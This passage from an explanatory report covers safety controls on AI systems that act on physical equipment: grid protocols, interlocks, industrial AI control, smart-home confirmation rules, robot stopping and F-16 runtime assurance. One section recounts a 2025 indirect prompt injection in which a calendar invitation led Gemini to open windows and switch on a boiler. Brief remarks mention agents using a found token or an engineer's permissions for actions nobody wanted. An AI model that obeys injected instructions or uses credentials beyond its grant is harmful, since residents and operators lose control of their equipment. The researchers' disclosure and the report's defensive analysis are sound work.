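In a power grid, the control room may be many kilometres from the circuit breaker it operates. DNP Users Group's *A DNP3 Protocol Primer* (2005) describes a protocol that electricity and water companies use to send such commands, often over noisy lines. A control-room computer can use it to trip a breaker, start a motor, open a valve or set a pressure. For riskier commands, DNP3 offers a procedure in two steps, called select-before-operate:

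1. The control room sends SELECT for a particular output, such as "trip breaker 7". The remote device arms the output but doesn't activate it.
2. The device confirms the selection, and the control room checks the reply.
3. The control room sends a matching OPERATE, and the device trips the breaker.

If OPERATE doesn't arrive in time, the device cancels the selection. Rockwell Automation's *Application Layer settings* lists a default timeout of 10 seconds for the company's controllers and a maximum of 65,535 seconds, or about 18 hours. A timeout that long would leave very little of the protection.

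IEC 61850, a newer standard for electrical substations, has a similar procedure. According to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*, the selection reserves the device for one client until the timeout. One version also requires the client to include the intended position in the selection, so both messages fully specify the same action.

| Problem | Does select-before-operate help? |
|---|---|
| Noise changes the breaker number in one message | Yes, because the messages no longer match, though DNP3's error checks catch most such faults first |
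| Two control rooms command the same breaker at once | Yes, in IEC 61850, because only the client that selected it can operate it |
| The OPERATE message arrives an hour late | Usually, because the selection has expired |
| An operator clicks on the wrong breaker | Only if the operator notices before the second step |
| An agent chooses the wrong breaker and sends both messages | No |
| An intruder on the network sends both messages | No, unless the device also checks who is sending |
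| Opening the breaker is dangerous at that moment | No |

The timeout protects against late requests, which caused many of the duplicates in Li's simulations. The pause between the two steps lets a human check the highlighted breaker again, but it doesn't help when software sends both messages automatically. A plant could let an agent select a breaker and leave the OPERATE to a human, but the protocols make this awkward. In IEC 61850, both messages must come from the same client, and in DNP3 the human might have only 10 seconds. A longer timeout can also mean a longer gap in data collection. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021) explains that the company's supervisory software stops polling a remote unit for data while a selection is pending. It would be better to get approval before the SELECT.

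Both protocols also allow a command to skip the selection step. Rockwell Automation's *DNP3 Application Layer function codes* lists a direct command that acts at once and a variant to which the device sends no reply, so the sender is left uncertain whether the device acted.

#### Who is sending the command

In IEC 61850, control with "enhanced security" means that the device supervises the operation and reports whether it succeeded, as Schneider Electric's *Control Models* explains. This helps avoid false reports of completed actions, but it doesn't prevent unauthorized access. NettedAutomation's *What is "Control with Enhanced Security"?* (2015) warns that the name has nothing to do with cyber security.

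*Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2021) found that neither basic DNP3 nor IEC 60870-5-104, its main counterpart outside North America, verifies who sent a message or whether someone altered it. Grid operators could neglect these checks while their networks ran over separate cables. But past attackers have got in through poorly separated office networks, and simple tools may then be enough to operate equipment.

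An extension, *DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* (2011), adds the missing check. Before a device acts on a command that would change an output, it sends the control room a random challenge. The control room must answer with a code calculated from the challenge, the command and a secret key. An altered command produces the wrong code, and a recording of an old exchange doesn't match the new challenge. The device can also tell individual users apart, but an agent that holds an operator's key would still pass the check, as the agent at PocketOS passed one with a token it had found.

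IEC 61850 messages have a field that distinguishes an operator's command from an automatic one. The sending software fills it in, so it is useful for logs but can't stop an agent that uses the operator's software.

### Interlocks and independent safety systems

An interlock allows or blocks a command based on the state of the equipment, regardless of who sent it. In a substation, a disconnector is a switch that isolates a line but can't safely interrupt a heavy current, so an interlock keeps it closed until the circuit breaker has cut the current. An operator's command to open the disconnector can therefore be blocked at first and allowed a minute later.

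In IEC 61850, the client can influence the interlock check. WinCC OA's *Command objects* lists four options for each command: check the interlock, check that two parts of the grid are synchronized, check both, or check neither. A device that doesn't support the setting ignores it. Inductive Automation's *system.iec61850* warns programmers to understand the setting before sending commands, because it can change how the interlock behaves. If an agent can choose "no check", the interlock can't be relied on to stop a command unless the device enforces it regardless of the setting.

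Many interlocks run in the same controller that regulates the process, so they fail when it does. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), a notice from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes such a failure in a unit that captures petrol vapour while tankers are filling. The controller failed and left the inlet and outlet valves open, and pressure from a storage tank pushed liquid through the unit and out of the air stack. Overfill prevention, overheating protection and emergency shutdown all relied on that controller.

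A safety instrumented system has its own sensor, logic and means of acting, such as a second shut-off valve. The international standard for the process industries, IEC 61511, requires this system to be separate from the ordinary controller unless the controller itself meets the standard. As HSE quotes it, the standard also allows the two systems to share a device only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. If both used one level gauge and it stuck, the controller would keep filling the tank and the safety system would not detect the rising level.

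Britain tightened its rules for petrol tanks after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, where roughly 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed from a tank. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) made fully automatic overfill protection the benchmark for large petrol tanks filled faster than 100 cubic metres an hour. The protection has to reach safety integrity level 1, the lowest of four. At that level it should fail in no more than one of every ten emergencies, so a site needs other protections as well.

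In a plant with an AI system, the main advantage of this arrangement is that the safety system doesn't have to interpret commands. If the tank level is too high, it closes the valve, whether an operator, an optimiser or an intruder opened it. The safety system also only has to cover the physical routes to one hazard, such as the pipes that lead into the tank, which an engineer can count, rather than every path a command might take.

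A safety system covers only the hazards that engineers anticipated. An AI system could waste steam or spoil a batch for weeks without reaching a trip point, the reading at which the safety system acts. The protection also depends on nobody being able to change the trip point or bypass the safety system, so an agent should have no write access to either.

Refusing an action isn't always the safe response in an industrial plant. A payment gate only has to do nothing to fail closed, but a plant's safety system may have to act. For example, a petrol inlet valve usually has a spring that closes it if the power fails, while a cooling-water valve on a reactor that generates its own heat should open.

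### Process safety time

Process safety time is the time between a fault and the dangerous event, if nothing intervenes. Suppose a pump is filling a petrol tank at 600 cubic metres an hour, or 10 a minute, and the level gauge sticks when there is room for another 400 cubic metres. The controller no longer registers any rise and keeps filling, so the process safety time is the 40 minutes until the tank overflows.

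An independent sensor trips when there is room for only 100 cubic metres, which is 30 minutes after the fault. The safety system therefore has 10 minutes to stop the flow. In general, the protection works if

$$t_{\text{sensor}} + t_{\text{logic}} + t_{\text{valve}} < \frac{V}{Q},$$

where $V$ is the space left when the level reaches the trip point and $Q$ is the rate of filling. This has the same form as the recovery-window inequality, with equipment instead of people doing the noticing and stopping. If the sensor takes 5 seconds, the logic 1 second and the valve 54 seconds to close, the total is 60 seconds. At most 10 more cubic metres enter the tank, and 90 remain free.

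If the sensor only sounds an alarm, an operator might not act in time to stop petrol from overflowing. Suppose the operator takes 4 minutes to rule out a false alarm and 3 more to reach a colleague by radio. The colleague then needs 5 minutes to walk to a hand valve and close it. After those 12 minutes, about 20 cubic metres (15 tonnes) of petrol have overflowed.

An overflow becomes unavoidable before any liquid spills. The automatic system needs 60 seconds to stop the flow, so it can't prevent an overflow if it starts when the tank has room for less than 10 cubic metres. A smaller tank with only 8 cubic metres above the sensor would overflow after 48 seconds, even if every part of the safety system worked as designed. Engineers could lower the trip point or fit a faster valve, but closing a valve too quickly on a long pipeline can cause a damaging pressure surge.

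If an AI system that optimises flow rates doubles the rate to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, the safety system has 5 minutes instead of 10. The large tank would still be safe, but another tank might not be, and a check on the level alone wouldn't reveal the change. The safety calculation therefore has to include the maximum flow rate, and the optimiser must not be able to exceed that rate.

### AI in working plants

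#### Google's data-centre cooling

Between 2016 and 2018, Google's data centres went from using AI to recommend cooling settings to letting it control cooling directly. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built the first system in 2016, and operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the settings themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this too much work and asked whether the system could achieve similar energy savings without them.

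In the later version, an AI system in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system discarded any action in which it had low confidence. Software in the cloud then checked the chosen action against safety limits the operators had set, and the data centre's local control system checked it against its own limits before carrying it out.

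The second check is closer to the execution boundary, so it could also catch a command that someone had altered in transit. But the local system both checked and executed the commands, so a fault there could have affected both the check and the execution. Under IEC 61511, this would not count as an independent safety system, although data-centre cooling is much less dangerous than a petrol tank.

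Operators could exit AI control at any time, returning the local system to its ordinary rules. Google also gave up some savings by restricting the AI system to a narrower operating range. Even so, the improvement in energy efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months.

#### A distillation column in Japan

The longest-running published example of AI control in a chemical plant is probably a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional automation couldn't keep the liquid level steady while making good use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. At the plant, which now belongs to ENEOS Materials, a reinforcement learning system from the automation company Yokogawa took over this job. Such systems learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

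Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes a system that learned by trial and error in a simulator. For the next six months, operators reviewed the system's valve settings and typed in those they accepted. The system started to set the valves itself only after that period, within fixed limits and with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks still active. ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier".

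In early 2022, the system ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Yokogawa (2023) announced the system's official adoption after almost a year of further operation. It used about 40% less steam than manual control, and by 2026 it had been in service for more than four years without problems caused by the model, according to Control Global.

Operators could stop the system and return to conventional control, but they were not always sure when they should. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that several operators phoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The process was slow enough to allow a phone call, but in a plant that could become dangerous within a minute, operators would need clear permission in advance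 to stop the system.

#### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal, which uses amine to clean natural gas, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents use the same reinforcement learning method as the one in Yokkaichi and are not LLMs choosing among tools. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator and introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied.

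In initial results, the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time. The announcement doesn't include how often the safety functions acted, which would be a better measure of the agents' safety than the energy savings. A plant can save steam by operating closer to its limits, but it would then trip more often.

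### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in total, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. The guidance covers machine learning in general, but its clearest warning is about LLMs, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and note that it can also invent plausible but false information. Such inventions are a problem even in systems that only give advice, because an operator may act on a reading the AI made up.

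The guidance states, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." But an operator can't personally approve closing a valve when a tank overflows in 48 seconds, so in fast processes people have to exercise this responsibility beforehand, by choosing the trip points, testing the equipment and deciding what the AI system may control.

The agencies advise plants to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them, but they don't forbid such control. The system in Yokkaichi sets its valves without approval for each change, but it has most of the other safeguards the agencies recommend, including a long test phase, fixed limits and a way to return to conventional control. The agencies also want plants to define in advance when to switch from AI to conventional automation, for example when the AI's performance falls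 below a threshold.

Another recommendation is to push data out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving the system a permanent connection back in. An AI system outside the network can then advise but can't send commands, whatever its instructions are, so this is a stronger restriction than telling it not to touch the valves. It also rules out arrangements like Google's, in which the cloud sent new settings into the data centre every five minutes. A plant that wants direct AI control has to run the system locally or accept an incoming connection.

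The guidance recommends that plants log an AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of human users and other machines. Otherwise, investigators would face the same difficulty as in the Amazon dispute, where the agent had the engineer's permissions.

CISA and its partners also worry that operators who rely on AI will lose the skills they need when it fails. In Yokkaichi, an AI system has adjusted two valves since 2022. If the plant went back to conventional control, operators would have to adjust them by hand about every 15 minutes. Those hired since 2022 may have had little practice at this unless the plant switches the system off from time to time.

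## Connected devices in homes and buildings

Like a chemical plant, a connected home has sensors, controllers and actuators, but it has no control room and usually no separate safety system. Commands also take a longer route. If someone asks a speaker to unlock a door three metres away, the request may pass through two companies' servers before it reaches the lock.

### From a spoken command to a bolt

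Suppose a user says "Alexa, unlock the front door". In a typical installation, the command passes through six stages:

1. **Assistant.** Amazon's servers turn the recording into a structured command for one particular lock.
2. **Maker's cloud.** Amazon sends the command to the lock maker's server, which checks that the user has linked this lock to their account.
3. **Hub.** The maker's server passes the command to a small box in the home that stays connected to the internet.
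4. **Radio link.** The hub sends the command to the lock, for example over Bluetooth.
5. **Device.** The lock's processor checks that the message is genuine and switches on the motor.
6. **Actuator.** The motor turns the bolt.

The lock's processor is the last component that can block an electronic command, and the only one that every such command must pass through. Commands from the manufacturer's phone app bypass the assistant, and those from a keypad on the door may go directly to the lock.

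According to Amazon, the unlock command has no parameters, so the lock's settings determine what it does. Nuki, a lock maker, explains that its lock unlocks a door without pulling the latch if the owner has registered the door as having a handle. If the owner has registered a knob or bar, the lock also pulls the latch and opens the door. As with the shop's refund, a check of the command alone would miss this difference.

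If a lock needs more than five seconds, the lock maker's server first sends Amazon a deferred reply, then a second one when the bolt has moved. The deferred reply doesn't show that the door is unlocked, because the bolt could still jam.

### Commands that wait for an offline device

Home devices often lose their connection, so many makers store commands until the device reconnects. AWS offers a "device shadow" for this, a record on its servers that mainly holds the device's desired and reported states. The desired state, as in Kubernetes, is what an app has asked for, and the reported state is what the device last reported. When the two differ, AWS sends the device the difference, as AWS's *Interacting with shadows* describes. The device makes the change and updates its reported state.

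Suppose a user turns on a heater from the office, not realising that the heater is offline.

| Time | Event | Desired | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | The user turns on the heater and AWS stores the command | On | Off |
| 19:00 | The user decides to spend the night elsewhere | On | Off |
| 23:30 | The heater reconnects and receives the difference | On | Off |
| 23:31 | The heater switches on in an empty flat | On | On |

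The user could have cancelled the command before 23:30 by changing the desired state back to "off". But an app that displays the desired state as the actual state would have shown the heater as running since 18:00, so the user might not have realised that the command could still be cancelled. In an office building, hundreds of devices could reconnect after the same network failure and apply their old commands at the same time.

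A desired state avoids some problems with retries. Delivering "21 degrees" twice has the same effect as delivering it once, whereas repeating "2 degrees warmer" after a lost acknowledgement would raise the temperature by 4 degrees. According to a reply in the AWS forum thread *IoT services shadow behavior*, a device that has been offline receives only the cumulative difference. If the user sets 24 degrees and then 19 while the heater is offline, it never receives the 24.

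#### Version numbers and expiry times

AWS's *Device Shadow service documents* describes a version number that goes up with every update. An app can use this number to avoid overwriting a change it hasn't read. A device can use it to ignore messages that arrive out of order. If version 9 turned the heater off, a late message with version 8 shouldn't turn it back on.

Version numbers don't help in the example above, because the command from 18:00 was still the newest one at 23:30. The heater needs an expiry rule that refuses a command if

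$$t_{\text{message}} - t_{\text{desired}} > L,$$

where $t_{\text{message}}$ is when AWS sent the message, $t_{\text{desired}}$ is when the app set the desired value, and $L$ is the longest acceptable delay. AWS supplies both times, so the rule works even on a device without a clock. With a limit of 15 minutes, the heater would have refused the command, which was five and a half hours old.

AWS can hold messages for devices that are often offline. A held message may still carry the time at which AWS first sent it, which would make an old command look new, so it is safer for a device to fetch a fresh copy of the shadow when it reconnects. EMQX, a vendor of software for connected devices, recommends fetching one, but its published start-up sequence then applies any waiting values without checking their age. A device that refuses a command should also report the refusal so that the app can clear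 the old value. Otherwise the old value will still be waiting the next time the device connects.

The right time limit depends on the command. Someone who asks to unlock a door probably wants it open within seconds, while a command to turn off a heater is still useful hours later and perhaps should never expire. Some delays are intentional. Apple's *Control your home with Siri* gives the example "Lock the front door at 8 pm", and the time limit for that command should start at 8 pm.

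### The same command in a different room

Whether a household command is dangerous often depends on facts that the command doesn't contain.

| Command | Usually harmless | Dangerous | What could detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the front door | The owner is standing outside | The owner is away and a burglar is outside | A key fob near the door |
| Close the garage door | The doorway is empty | A child is under the door | A light beam across the doorway |
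| Turn on the heater | Someone is in the room | The flat is empty and clothes are drying on the heater | A presence sensor, or a cut-off once the heater gets too hot |

Opening a garage door can let a burglar in, and if a timer or a second command then closes it, the door can hit someone standing underneath.

The owner can physically reverse any of these commands in seconds, but that doesn't undo harm that has already happened, such as a burglar entering through an unlocked door or a garage door injuring someone as it closes.

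Assistants can take some of this context into account. Google's guide for device makers, *Secondary User Verification*, suggests asking for extra confirmation before opening a door unless the owner's key fob is nearby. A nearby fob is good evidence that the owner is at the door, but it can't detect a child under a garage door.

### Checks inside the device

Many electric heaters contain a thermal cut-off, a switch that opens when it gets too hot. One common type has a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. The heater's current flows through this switch, so the cut-off works whether the command came from an assistant, a phone, a schedule or the button on the front. It needs no network connection or software. It also protects a simple heater on a smart plug, where the plug's software may have no information about what is plugged in.

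A cut-off reacts only to its own temperature. It won't stop a heater from running normally in an empty flat all weekend, and a curtain touching a hot surface could catch fire before the heater overheats.

#### Garage doors

US law requires similar protection in garage doors. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* covers home garage door openers made since 1993. A closing door must start to reverse within two seconds of touching an obstruction, except in the first foot (30 cm) of its travel. Testers check this over 50 cycles, with objects that include one an inch high on the floor.

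The mechanism sits inside the opener's housing, according to a later notice from the Consumer Product Safety Commission. It must keep working even if the external wiring breaks or an external sensor fails. A cloud service or a user with a phone could hardly receive a warning, decide and send a command back within two seconds.

Most garage door openers also use a light beam across the doorway. If something blocks the beam, a closing door reverses and an open door won't start to close, so the beam can prevent any contact. If a faulty switch or relay disables the protection, the opener has to leave the door near the top and stop working. This is safest for anyone underneath but leaves the garage open to burglars.

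Closing the door by phone is riskier because the user may not be able to see it. According to the copy on LegalFix, the rule therefore requires the owner to enable this feature deliberately, and the opener to sound an alarm and flash a light for at least five seconds before the door moves. The industry association DASMA adds that the opener must have a second obstruction sensor, such as a light beam, and be used with a sectional door, which is made of hinged panels.

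If an obstruction stops the door from closing on two remote attempts, the opener must ignore further remote attempts (DASMA, 2020). Agent software that treats a reversed door as a failed call might keep retrying, but the opener enforces the limit even if the software has none.

Common types of opener must also have a handle that disconnects the door from the motor. ULSE's *Automatic Garage Door Standards* describes the handle as a last resort, for use during power cuts or when every other safety feature has failed.

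### The 2025 calendar invitation attack

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant open windows, switch on a boiler and operate lights. The attack was an indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads for the user. The victim only had to use the assistant normally, such as by asking about upcoming events. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and informed Google in February 2025. They later demonstrated the attacks at the Black Hat security conference, according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*.

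As with the token at PocketOS, the assistant's permission was valid, but the user had never wanted the action.

Nassi and colleagues rated how harmful each attack would be. They rated all three kinds of device as easy to switch back, but considered open windows much worse than the other two because burglars could climb in and outsiders could photograph the residents. An attack on the boiler or lights might cost up to $100 if the user is away and doesn't notice for hours or days. Overall, they rated the risk from opened windows "critical" and from the boiler and lights "high". They rated ten of their 14 attacks as high risk or worse, which is 71%, although the paper gives 73%.

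They estimate that a set of defences would lower the window risk to "medium". One of these would stop the assistant from operating devices after reading outside material unless the user confirms. The estimate is fragile because, with the defences in place, the attack's likelihood score averages about 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which it would count as "moderately likely". Raising any of the six factors in that average by one point would return the risk to "high".

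#### What Google changed

In a statement for the paper, Google listed three new defences: more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and better detection of injected instructions. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks had operated real devices. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives an example of a confirmation in which a user asks Gemini to delete a day's events, and Gemini lists them and waits for approval. The post doesn't mention home devices, so it doesn't show which of them now require confirmation.

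*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists user confirmation among the defences that follow fixed rules, which Google can update faster than it can retrain a model. Such a rule can stop an action even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. Gavish also warns that nobody can "solve" prompt injection once and move on.

Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button before an action, and a button to reverse the action afterwards. They regard the countdown as a last resort because it relies on the user to stop the attack. The countdown, like Gmail's "Undo" button, only helps if the user is looking at the screen.

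### Confirmation rules in 2026

The main home assistants have strict rules for doors but often none for heaters. Google won't certify a device maker's integration with Google Assistant unless it asks for a PIN before actions such as unlocking a lock, disarming an alarm, or opening a door, garage, gate or window. The maker's server refuses the first command and requests the PIN. The assistant asks the user for it and resends the command with the answer, which the server checks.

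These rules depend on how the maker registers a device. A motor needs a PIN if it is registered as a window, but not if it is registered as a curtain. The label can also vary by region. Meross' *How to use Alexa voice command* explains that Alexa treats the company's garage door openers as garages in the US, UK and Europe, but as locks elsewhere.

Google's Gemini app can't complete security actions that need a PIN. According to Google, it opens the Google Home app or gives the user a link to it instead. An injected instruction therefore can't make Gemini complete such an action by itself. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, the user ElPell complains of no longer being able to open a garage door by voice from a watch while cycling. The app can still turn on heaters without a PIN, though Google warns users not to rely on it where a device's failure to start or stop could injure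 someone.

Alexa can unlock a door only after the owner enables unlocking for that lock in the Alexa app. According to the lock maker Nuki, Alexa always asks for a security code before unlocking. Other people in the room may overhear a spoken code, and Schlage, another lock maker, recommends changing it regularly. Owners of Schlage locks can also include unlocking in an Alexa routine, a sequence of actions set up in advance.

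Apple requires users to unlock their phone before Siri will unlock a door, so they don't have to speak a code. A HomePod, Apple's smart speaker, can't unlock eufy's locks by voice. Apple, however, lists "Turn on the heater" as an ordinary command.

Frequent confirmations can also lead people to look for ways around them. The Apple forum post *How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry* (December 2025) asked whether a "dummy switch" could open a garage without the phone check. If it can, anyone or anything able to operate that switch could also open the garage.

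## Robots, vehicles and aircraft that must stop in time

A garage door moves slowly enough to start reversing within two seconds of touching someone. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time, so its checks have to take effect before any contact.

### Many small commands

A robot arm's movement results from many commands rather than a single commit. Its controller sends the motors a new command perhaps 50 times a second, and each changes the arm's position or speed only slightly. Refusing the latest command doesn't stop the arm, which keeps moving at the speed earlier commands gave it until something slows it down.

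Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are too slow to calculate every command separately, so they output short sequences of commands called "chunks". *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) uses chunks of 50 commands lasting 20 milliseconds each. By default, the robot carries out the first 25 commands, then pauses while the model calculates a new chunk from a new image. If someone reaches into the robot's path just after the model has received an image, the robot moves for half a second without responding to them. In that time, an arm moving at 1 metre a second would travel half a metre.

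Black and colleagues removed the pauses by having the model calculate the next chunk of commands while the robot carries out the current one. The calculation took about 0.12 seconds, during which the robot carried out about six more commands from the old chunk. Their method "freezes" those commands and fits the new chunk to them. When they added 0.2 seconds of delay, as a distant server might, the method froze about 16 commands. *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts that such delays will grow as models get larger and run on remote computers.

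The model can no longer change the frozen commands, but a component between the model and the motors can still block them. A stop signal should go to that component, because a new instruction to the model would take effect only with the next chunk. In the same experiments, two older methods that average overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate strongly enough under added delay to trigger the robot's own protective stop.

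Other researchers are trying to make robots carry out their chunks faster, as in *Same Path, Less Time* (2026). Faster robots are more productive, but doubling a robot's speed roughly quadruples its braking distance.

### Two stopping distances

Factories often surround a robot with light beams that stop it when someone breaks them. The beams have to be far enough away that the robot stops before the person reaches it. The traditional formula for this distance is

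$$S = K \times T + C,$$

where $K$ is the person's speed, $T$ is the time from breaking the beam until the machine has stopped, and $C$ allows for how far a hand can get past the beams before they react. For a person walking at 1,600 mm/s and a machine that stops in 0.45 seconds, $S$ is 720 mm plus $C$.

The current edition of the standard behind this formula, ISO 13855, came out in November 2024. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, it replaces $C$ with two terms:

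$$S = K \times T + D_{DS} + Z.$$

$D_{DS}$ covers reaching past the safeguard, and $Z$ covers things like measurement errors and weakening brakes. The walking part of the example is still 720 mm. For hands and arms, $K$ is 2,000 mm/s, which gives 900 mm, but the standard allows the lower walking speed when the result exceeds 500 mm.

The formula doesn't cover people who are running, jumping or falling, or children under 14 (ISO, 2024). Someone running at 4 metres a second would travel 1.8 metres before the machine in the example stopped.

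The new edition also covers machines that move towards the person. Suppose a mobile robot is travelling at 1 metre a second, takes 0.15 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds. It travels 300 mm before it stops, so the distance increases from 720 to 1,020 mm, plus the two supplements.

For a vehicle and a stationary obstacle, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

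where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes act, and $a$ the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car travels 7 metres before it starts to brake and 14 metres while braking, or 21 metres in total.

| Speed | Stopping distance with 0.5 s delay | With 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 17 m |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 35 m |
| 100 km/h | 69 m | 97 m |

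At 50 km/h, the extra second adds 14 metres to the stopping distance. If the obstacle is 21 metres away, the car with the shorter delay stops just in front of it, while the other car has barely begun to brake and hits it at almost 50 km/h.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises:

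- **Category 0:** cut the power to the motors immediately.
- **Category 1:** use the motors to bring the machine to a halt, then cut the power.
- **Category 2:** bring the machine to a halt and leave the power on.

Category 0 needs the least equipment to work, and a motor without power can't restart the machine. But it can't slow the machine either, so the machine may coast or depend on mechanical brakes. An electromagnetic gripper would drop its load. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, gives category 1 as the default for the controller's automatic stop. The motors slow the robot, and the controller removes their power after about one second. This stop is gentler, but it relies on the motors and their electronics working correctly for that second.

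Cutting power is worst for machines that need it to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop can make a walking humanoid fall, which may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. A legged robot also needs a few steps to stop, and Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users to allow about a metre on flat ground and more on slopes. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its safe response has to be another manoeuvre.

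### Handing control to a backup

Runtime assurance is a method for machines whose main controller is too complex to verify. A simple monitor watches the machine and lets the main controller's commands through until the machine gets close to a state it couldn't recover from. The monitor then hands control to a trusted backup, such as a program that brakes or levels the wings. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers then only have to verify the monitor and the backup. That verification doesn't get harder when the main controller becomes more complex, and it doesn't have to be repeated when the controller changes. The method therefore suits neural networks, though Hobbs and colleagues still want some evidence that the main controller is safe.

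The monitor has to distinguish states that are acceptable now from states that will stay acceptable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles an hour toward a wall two feet (60 cm) away. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but nothing can prevent the collision.

The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup can still keep the machine safe. Let $x$ be the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and let $h(x)$ be a safety margin that is negative when the machine breaks a limit. Let $\varphi_b(t, x)$ be the state after time $t$ if the backup takes over at $x$. Then $x$ is in the recoverable set if

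$$h(\varphi_b(t,x)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } 0 \le t \le T, \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi_b(T,x) \in C_b,$$

where $C_b$ contains states that the backup can safely maintain indefinitely, such as standing still or flying level. In words, the machine breaks no limit during the rescue and ends up somewhere safe. For a car whose backup is to brake, the set contains every state in which the distance to the obstacle, $D$, is at least $v^2/2a$, if the brakes act immediately.

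#### The control barrier condition

A monitor that only switches between the main controller and the backup can interrupt abruptly. A control barrier function makes the correction gradual. Let $H(x)$ be a margin that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The filter accepts a command only if

$$\frac{dH}{dt} \ge -\alpha H(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If a command fails the test, the filter typically replaces it with the closest one that passes.

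For the car, the margin is $H = D - v^2/2a$. At 50 km/h, with braking of 7 m/s² and $\alpha$ equal to 1 per second, the filter stops the car from speeding up once the margin falls to 14 metres. At 7 metres, the car must brake at 3.5 m/s² or harder, and at zero it must brake fully. The guarantee depends on the assumed braking. If the car can brake at only 5 m/s² on a wet road, the filter overestimates the margin and acts too late.

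In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used a modified F-16 fighter jet to flight-test a filter based on this theory. The filter mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, and the backup's share rises from 0 to 1 as the aircraft nears the edge of the recoverable set. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, area and g-force, even when the pilot tried to exceed them. They designed the filter to supervise AI as well, but a human was flying in these tests.

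### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16s since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. Such crashes caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. Often the pilot had lost consciousness or become disoriented.

The system repeatedly carries out these steps:

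1. It calculates the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation.
2. It reads the terrain ahead from a digital map, loaded before take-off, and reduces it to a profile of the highest points.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now.
4. If that path is about to touch the profile, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five g.

The third step tests whether the aircraft is still in the recoverable set. A fixed minimum altitude would be a worse test, because an aircraft in a steep, fast dive needs much more height to recover than one in a shallow descent.

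#### Why it acts late

Six earlier warning systems had not reduced the F-16's accident rate. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond to warnings, and conscious pilots got so many premature warnings that they ignored the systems or switched them off. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) lists the design priorities of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots would disable a system that kept interrupting them.

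In test flights, pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from the ground. The designers therefore let the system wait until 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of "available reaction time" remain, which is how long it could still delay the recovery. This is too short for a pilot to react but long enough for a computer, and a pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot fainted in a turn at almost nine g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

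#### Its record

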